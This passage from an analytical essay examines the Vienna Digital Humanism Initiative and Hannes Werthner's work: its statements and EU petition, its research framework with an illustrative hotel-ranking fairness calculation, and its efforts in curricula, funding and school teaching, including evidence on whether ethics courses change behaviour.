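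### Lectures, statements and a petition

The later activities belong to the Digital Humanism Initiative, in which Werthner is one of many participants. Its public online lectures began in June 2020 with Moshe Vardi on the lessons of the pandemic. The initiative's *News, Events, and Highlights* lists a debate on contact tracing between Larus and Alfonso Fuggetta in July 2020, and later talks by the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and a Commission official, Irina Orssich, on the planned AI rules. The lectures inform people but contain no demands, so their influence on policy is hard to trace.

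The Digital Humanism Initiative (2023) responded to ChatGPT that March with a statement asking for timely regulation, an informed public, AI as a "public social good" under democratic government, and a fair chance for academics to set research directions independently of large corporations. Werthner moderated the statement's online presentation. In December 2023 EU negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, but the European Parliament was already debating them when the statement appeared, and nobody has documented that the statement influenced the rules.

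The statement also shows how hard it is to follow the joint essay's advice. Under the heading "some basic facts", the Initiative told the public that such systems lack "reasoning and abstraction capabilities". That was a defensible view of the chatbots of early 2023, but it was science in the making, and it has since become harder to defend.

In February 2025 the Initiative published an open letter, which became a petition to the European Parliament. It asked the EU to do four things:

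- enforce fully the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits the power of the largest ones
- press on with the AI Act towards full implementation in 2026
- work with other countries on common standards
- carry out the proposals for investment and closer integration in two reports by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi

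The last request sits uneasily with the others, since Draghi's report also complains that EU digital rules burden innovative companies.

Erich Prem, a philosopher, technology consultant and president of the Association of Digital Humanism, presented the petition to the Parliament's petitions committee on 16 July 2025. According to the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Written response to our petition by the European Commission*, all the parties supported it, and the committee forwarded it to two other committees. The Commission's reply, in the European Parliament's *Notice to Members* (2025), was friendly but made no new commitments. The Commission agreed that claims of censorship were misleading, said that enforcement was independent of trade talks with the United States, and listed fourteen open proceedings under the DSA.

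Two months later, in November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. In Amnesty International's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*, 127 organisations had already warned that the package would covertly dismantle protections. On the DMA, members of the Parliament moved towards the petition's position. Agence Europe's *MEPs implore European Commission to toughen up implementation of Digital Markets Act* describes a 2026 draft resolution against yielding to American "political pressure". No published source links the resolution to the petition, whose documented effects are a hearing, two referrals and a reply.

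The Initiative issued another statement, *In Defense of Dignity and Independence*, dated September 2025 in its calendar. It asked readers to stay vigilant and to support those who defend the European approach against the US administration. It also said that the petitions committee had kept the petition open, and that this provided a legal and political means of objecting if the EU backs down. The committee can ask questions but cannot compel the Commission to act, so the petition is only a weak means of objecting.

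The statement dismisses the argument that regulation hinders innovation as "demonstrably false", but economists have not settled the question. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022) found that the EU's data protection law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones arriving. Perhaps better privacy justified these losses, but academics who promise to admit uncertainty should have mentioned them.

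Werthner admitted that the manifesto was "mostly preaching to the choir", and the same is true of the open letter. The Digital Humanism Initiative's *Digital Humanism presented the Open Letter on Wednesday 16 July 2025* (2025) counts 409 signatures, including Werthner's, although the total includes several duplicates and an entry named "test test". More than twenty signatories gave TU Wien as their affiliation, and a large share of the others work at universities. The petition did more than the signatures to reach beyond existing supporters, because it put the letter in front of politicians who had not chosen to read it.

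### A field or a movement?

Whether such campaigning counts as scholarship depends partly on what digital humanism is. Prem (2024), in *Principles of digital humanism*, calls it an academic movement with social and political aims. He points out that names ending in "-ism", such as liberalism or socialism, stand for beliefs that people want to spread, unlike "biology". In his view, digital humanism could not yet count as a discipline because it lacked its own methods, body of knowledge, curricula and institutes. He finds its positions often liberal or social democratic, occasionally mildly Marxist and sometimes conservative, and concludes that it is non-partisan.

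Prem's criticism is more telling because he is an insider. He writes that digital humanism is "not yet fully convincing", especially because it offers few technological alternatives, and that developers cannot use it directly as a guide. He adds that companies have begun to adopt the term but reinterpret it. They like the parts about friendly interfaces and inclusion but find limits on their own power harder to accept.

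Digital humanism has since gained some of what it was missing, including a doctoral college and a first research conference in November 2025. These could turn it into a research field without making it neutral. Medicine aims to heal people and is still a science, because a trial can show that a treatment fails. Digital humanists would need to be just as willing to publish a finding that a law they campaigned for did not work. Until then, a professor who speaks for the movement should say so, and use the university's authority only on questions where the professor has evidence.

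### Who makes the new knowledge?

The manifesto describes universities as the places where people produce new knowledge. Werthner himself has questioned this, writing that academic institutions are less and less able to keep up with the few companies that can afford to train very large AI systems.

Theoretical computer science looked safer, since it needs little equipment. Then, on 23 November 2026, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (November 2026), in "VP ≠ VNP", called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". The problem concerns two sums computed from a square table of numbers. The determinant adds some products of the entries and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. A computer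 can find the determinant quickly by a shortcut. Researchers had only conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut. The proofs Aaronson describes establish this for ordinary numbers by showing that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

The manifesto's description is therefore out of date if it means that universities are the main source of new knowledge in every part of computing. The case Werthner made to Reisinger is less affected, because people can criticise a technology they didn't invent. Academics also supplied much of what the companies built on. Leslie Valiant posed the problem in 1979 as a university researcher, and others spent decades working out what a proof would have to overcome.

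Theorems are also the corporate results that least need independent scrutiny by universities. According to Aaronson, both proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions for the proof checker Lean, so outsiders can verify them without trusting either company. Outsiders cannot verify a company's assurance that its recommender system does not harm teenagers, because the relevant data are on the company's servers. The more research moves into companies, the more the public needs people outside them who can test such assurances, which strengthens Werthner's case for independent universities.

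Academics can only contradict a company effectively if they can examine what it does. Larus and colleagues asked for public research money in 2018 partly so that Europe would not depend mainly on industry for its knowledge of machine learning. Researchers need access to data as much as they need money. Under rules in force since October 2025, the DSA lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society. This right is perhaps the best reason for academics to defend the law, but the Initiative's open letter does not mention it. It does not cover AI companies' unreleased models, which outsiders can usually examine only on the companies' terms.

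## How would he change research and the teaching of informatics?

Werthner wants researchers from several disciplines to choose a question together, before anyone builds anything. He proposes a framework for this in his own chapter of *Introduction to Digital Humanism*, a textbook that Werthner, Ghezzi and colleagues (2024) edited. It has three parts:

- problem areas, such as platforms, AI, privacy and work
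- disciplines, from informatics and engineering to the social sciences and the humanities
- activities, from research and experiments to innovation, education, communication and political intervention

In the problem area of platforms, a research group could study the booking site where a change in the ranking cost a small guesthouse its summer trade. Economists could measure how much trade such guesthouses lose, computer scientists could build a different ranking, and lawyers could work out what the site owes the hotels it lists. The group could then teach the case to students or present it to legislators.

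A conventional research plan would probably end with communication. Werthner adds political intervention because he thinks unequal economic and political power influences how technology develops. If he is right, a better ranking could fail even if its design is sound.

### The roadmap of 2022

Prem, Hardman and colleagues (2022) had already published part of this framework as a research plan, the *Research, Innovation, and Education Roadmap for Digital Humanism*. The plan came out of the Digital Humanism Initiative's fourth workshop in March 2022 and appeared that April. Werthner was one of its four editors, and he and Peter Knees, a professor of informatics at TU Wien, later revised its table for the textbook.

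The table lists seven critical issues across the top: AI and human control, labour and automation, surveillance, platforms and monopolies, online media and fake news, digital sovereignty, and the environment. Sixteen research topics are listed down the side, including explainability, privacy and content moderation. A cross means the researchers consider a topic essential to an issue.

The row on fairness has five crosses. Under AI, the question is how biased the training data are. Under labour, it is how to divide tasks between a system and the people who work with it. Under platforms, it is what fair participation by clients would look like, and under online media, how to distribute interesting content among groups of users. Under the environment, it is how to represent different interests fairly, since environmental measures often involve economic trade-offs.

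Surprisingly, the fairness row has no cross under surveillance, even though Robin Pocornie complained that exam-monitoring software, a form of surveillance, was discriminatory. Two other rows, on norms and ethics and on regulation, have a cross under every issue, so they cannot help a funder decide where to start.

Werthner calls the table a first step and admits that it omits the disciplines each topic needs. This omission is serious because the disciplines are one of the three parts of his framework. Without them, a computer scientist could treat fairness as purely technical and respond with another formula for measuring it.

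Research on these topics may also complicate the manifesto's principles. One row covers cooperation between machines and people. The manifesto says humans must make the decisions that can affect human rights, yet *It Is Simple, It Is Complicated* cites work by the psychologists Paul Meehl and Daniel Kahneman on simple statistical formulas that outperform experts. It also cites a 2011 study in which parole boards ruled more favourably at the start of the day or after a food break. Critics replied that the cases did not come up in random order, so the breaks may explain less than the study suggested. Werthner and his two co-authors conclude that the real question is how and when to combine humans and machines. Psychologists can test which combination makes fewer mistakes, but lawyers and legislators have to decide who is responsible for the mistakes that remain.

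### Fair to whom?

Fairness in search results is Werthner's main example of a problem that informatics cannot solve alone. The numbers below are an invented illustration.

A booking site lists five chain hotels and five family hotels. A view of a chain hotel leads to a booking 10% of the time, and a view of a family hotel 6% of the time. If the site's ranking gives 80 of 100 views to the chain hotels and 20 to the family hotels, the expected number of bookings is 80 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.06 = 9.2. If each group gets 50 views, the expected number is 50 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.06 = 8.0.

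The equal split therefore reduces the site's bookings by 1.2, or about 13%, but raises the family hotels' bookings from 1.2 to 3. Two other rules are also arguably fair. The site could distribute views in proportion to the booking rates, or it could choose the split that gives both groups the same number of bookings.

| Rule | Views (chain / family) | Expected bookings (chain / family) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
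| Favour the chains | 80 / 20 | 8.0 / 1.2 | 9.2 |
| Views in proportion to booking rates | 62.5 / 37.5 | 6.25 / 2.25 | 8.5 |
| Equal views | 50 / 50 | 5.0 / 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Equal bookings | 37.5 / 62.5 | 3.75 / 3.75 | 7.5 |

A programmer could implement any of these rules and calculate what each one costs, but the calculation cannot show which rule is right, because the rules favour different people. The site earns commission on bookings, so it would prefer to give the chains all 100 views, which would earn it the most. Travellers may prefer this too, if bookings reflect what they like. The family hotels would prefer equal views or equal bookings.

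Other disciplines can supply facts that might change the choice. Perhaps only 6% of family hotels' views lead to bookings because earlier rankings hid the hotels and they have few reviews. An economist could test this by having the site show them more often for some months and checking whether the rate rises. A sociologist could find out what happens to a village when its guesthouses close. A lawyer would know that a 2019 EU regulation required booking sites to disclose the main parameters of their rankings but did not prescribe a ranking.

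Werthner writes that fairness "obviously" needs sociology, political science and economics. He is right, but research in these disciplines cannot settle what is fair either. If the rate stays at 6%, a person or a parliament still has to decide whether the survival of family hotels is worth losing 1.2 bookings in every hundred views. Interdisciplinary research can inform that decision by showing what would be lost under each option and who would lose it.

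### Why such research is difficult

Werthner acknowledges that researchers from different fields struggle to find a common language in which everyone means the same thing by a term. For a statistician, for example, "bias" is a systematic error in an estimate, while for a lawyer it suggests discrimination. For someone who builds neural networks, it can be a constant that the network adds to a sum. A team could agree to remove bias from a system and discover months later that its members had meant different things.

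Universities also organise research in silos, and Werthner thinks this hurts young researchers most. They work across several research communities but aren't specialised enough to be at the centre of any, so reviewers often mark them down and they fail to get funding.

He offers no figures, but other researchers do. Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua (2016) examined 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council and found that the more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely it was to be funded. Ye Sun and colleagues (2021) found a more hopeful pattern in 44,419 British grants. Researchers with grants from several disciplines published work with less impact at first than comparable specialists did, but they won more funding in the long run. That study covered only people who had already won a grant, so it cannot show how many others gave up early. Together the two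 studies suggest that Werthner is right to worry most about the start of a career.

Finally, he warns that people who work across disciplines may end up knowing "too little about too many things". The best protection is probably to train people thoroughly in one discipline before teaching them to work with others.

### What Vienna has built

Vienna's funders have tried to remove some of these obstacles. In 2020 the Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF) launched its first major call for digital humanism projects, in which computer scientists were to work with researchers from the humanities and social sciences. A second research call followed in 2023. In 2022 the fund and the Vienna Business Agency also supported plans to bring the principles of digital humanism into local institutions and companies. WWTF's *Digital Humanism Roadmaps* describes one of these grants, €40,000 for the Complexity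 Science Hub, a Viennese institute where digital humanism was not a formal part of the research.

A larger investment is the doctoral college that TU Wien, the University of Vienna and WU Wien, the city's business university, opened in October 2024. WWTF's *Vienna Doctoral College on Digital Humanism* lists its funding as €1,799,999 until September 2029. The Digital Humanism Initiative advertised two rounds of five places in 2025. If the college filled all ten and spent the whole sum on them, it would spend about €180,000 per place. The college wants its students to be experts in their own fields who can also work across disciplines, which is a sensible answer to the danger of knowing too little. But the college alone cannot change how reviewers elsewhere will treat its graduates.

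The first research conference on digital humanism, in November 2025, shows that there is work to publish. According to TU Wien, it received 98 submissions, from which the reviewers selected 30 full papers and 12 short ones. One of the four sections of the proceedings, edited by Hagedorn, Schmid and Woltran (2025), is titled "Breaking Interdisciplinary Silos", but the other three cover computer science, ethics and law, and the political and social sciences, so the book largely keeps the old divisions between disciplines.

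In a July 2024 interview with Wiesinger, *TU Wien Should Have a Philosophy Department*, Werthner wondered why Austrian universities do not cooperate more in computer science, and added that this was perhaps naive. On 24 June 2026, the three universities from the doctoral college and the Central European University presented the Center for Digital Humanism Vienna. The city's APA-OTS press release, *Neues Center for Digital Humanism Vienna stärkt Wien als internationale Hauptstadt* (2026), names the federal science ministry and the city as further backers and Knees as designated director.

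The Center is to coordinate large interdisciplinary projects and advise politicians and officials. According to News.at's *Orientierung in turbulenter Zeit* (2026), 15 to 20 people will work there once it is fully running. The city did not announce a budget, so it is hard to judge how many large projects the Center could support. The Center will need the freedom to criticise the governments that pay for it.

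Knees also holds a UNESCO chair in digital humanism, with Julia Neidhardt as co-chair. Werthner deserves some credit for these later institutions because he started the manifesto and helped edit the roadmap and the textbook, but other people secured and run them.

### One course, but no degree

In teaching, Werthner wants curricula that combine engineering with the social sciences and the humanities. He acknowledges that informatics departments around the world have added ethics, either as a separate course or within technical subjects. But in the 2024 chapter he writes that a broad interdisciplinary curriculum is still missing, and he asks how to integrate other disciplines without losing scientific depth. This is difficult partly because a master's degree in Austria usually has only 120 credits, so adding sociology leaves less room for technical subjects such as algorithms.

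The Initiative's own attempt has made little progress. By about 2021 it had formed a working group with Aurora, a network of European universities, to develop a curriculum, and the 2024 chapter still mentions Aurora as a promising step. But the planned master's programme does not seem to have started. TU Wien's overview of its digital humanism activities, which runs to 2026, lists a master's course but no master's degree.

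The course is small. It was worth three credits, or 2.5% of a degree, and belonged to two English-language master's programmes, according to *Digital Humanism VU (Werthner)*, a page on the informatics students' wiki VoWi. In winter 2019 a student complained that one of the four guest lectures would be in German. By winter 2021 Knees, Neidhardt and Mete Sertkan were teaching the course, with lectures followed by work in groups of three to five students.

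Other Austrian universities have gone further without him. *Understanding the Digital Society* (Eigner, 2021) announced a joint master's programme at two Graz universities that combines computer science with economics, sociology, psychology and law. Werthner therefore overstated slightly when he said that a broad curriculum is missing, though the subjects listed for Graz include none from the humanities. IT:U (2026), a new university in Linz, has a 120-credit master's in interdisciplinary computing. The university expects some graduates to become digital transformation consultants and innovation managers, which suggests a less critical purpose than his.

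The textbook, which grew out of a 2022 summer school at TU Wien, is the most widely available result. It is free, and each chapter includes questions for students. Teachers can use it for a whole course or add single chapters to courses in other subjects. By October 2024 readers had downloaded the Initiative's books more than a million times, which shows wide interest but doesn't measure how many people learned from them.

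### Philosophers at a technical university

When Wiesinger asked how disciplines and society could interact more, Werthner answered that TU Wien should have a philosophy department. He explained that philosophy is about reflection, especially on meaning. Technical things create meaning "in a material way", so the people who make them need to reflect on it.

He also said he does not like the word "skill". He thinks a university should teach people to put knowledge in order and in context, and that this distinguishes it from a *Fachhochschule*, a university of applied sciences.

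He gave weather forecasting as an example. Google DeepMind's system, he said, forecasts better than every scientific weather model, although it is not a model in the usual sense, one that helps people understand the weather. He asked how science should respond and admitted that he had no answer. The example is less clear-cut than he suggests, because such systems learn from past weather data that physical models helped to reconstruct. Still, philosophers can teach engineers something about whether a correct prediction without an explanation counts as science.

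A new department could become another silo, with its own journals and students. Harvard has avoided this since 2017 by sending philosophers into existing computer science courses to teach the ethical side of that week's technical topic. This approach would suit Werthner's purpose better than a department that had little contact with engineers.

### Starting at school

The manifesto calls for teaching to start early, and Werthner has taken that message to schools. On 10 June 2024 he spoke at the Gymnasium Stubenbastei, a secondary school in Vienna, to teachers from several schools, parents and students. TU Wien's informatics faculty summarises the event in *What answers can Digital Humanism provide for AI in teaching and education?* (2024). One question was whether students still need to learn to read and write on their own when they have ChatGPT. The discussion afterwards showed that teachers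 have little time beyond the set curriculum and few good materials.

The school has since gained an elective called "Artificial Intelligence and Digital Humanism". The faculty, TU Wien Informatics, planned it for the winter term of 2025, along with a schoolbook, according to its slides *The Role of Universities in a Platform Dominated World*. A single elective reaches only the students who choose it, so it falls far short of the manifesto's demand for general education.

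Giovanni Adorni of the University of Genoa thinks that digital humanists approach education too defensively. *Cyber Humanism in Education* traces this to the way they separate people from technology. If people are seen mainly as subjects to protect and technologies mainly as objects to regulate, teachers will concentrate on preventing plagiarism, bias and surveillance, and pay less attention to how AI changes what learning is. Adorni would have students ask an AI system for several contrasting solutions, then compare and criticise them. He would also give students and teachers a say in the rules for using AI.

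These are good exercises, and Werthner has no reason to oppose them. The question about writing at the Stubenbastei was also about how learning changes, so the charge of defensiveness does not fit that event well. But Adorni goes too far in describing AI systems as co-authors of knowledge and agents in social networks. Werthner's argument about responsibility requires a clear distinction between a system and its makers. If the system is an agent, a company can more easily blame it for a harmful result.

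### Does ethics teaching change what students do?

The evidence on ethics courses is thin. Noelle Brown and colleagues (2024) reviewed 100 papers on teaching ethics in university computing courses. In 69 of them, the researchers evaluated the teaching, mostly through students' self-reports, course evaluations and teachers' reflections. These methods show whether students liked a course or felt they had learned something, but not what the students later did at work.

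Matthew Kopec and colleagues (2023) found encouraging results of this limited kind at Northeastern University in Boston, where teachers add short modules on values to ordinary computer science courses. The modules seemed to improve students' moral attitudes, and students felt better prepared for ethical questions in their careers. Northeastern has no doctoral programme in philosophy, so TU Wien could probably run similar modules without a large philosophy department.

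A study of decisions by Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018) was less encouraging. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short descriptions of ethical problems at work. Participants who were told to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest professional body in computing, made much the same decisions as the others. The study tested a reminder rather than a course, but it suggests that giving people a set of principles achieves little.

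Some of the best evidence on behaviour comes from outside computing. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 Californian students either to a class on the ethics of eating meat or to one on charitable giving. Each group read an article and discussed it for 50 minutes. The researchers then examined campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among those who had discussed meat and stayed at 52% in the other group.

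A single discussion can therefore change what people do, at least for a while. But an engineer at a booking site decides on a ranking together with managers, advertisers and colleagues, while students choose their own lunch. Ethics teaching probably helps most with decisions that people can make alone. For shared decisions, an engineer also needs to know how the market works and how people change its rules, so there is good reason to teach economics, law and politics alongside ethics.

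This is a reason to try a broad curriculum, but a broad curriculum could fail too. TU Wien could find out more with the course it already has. Without mentioning fairness, its teachers could ask students who have taken the course, and similar students on the waiting list, to design a hotel ranking. The teachers would then count how many students in each group asked what would happen to the family hotels.
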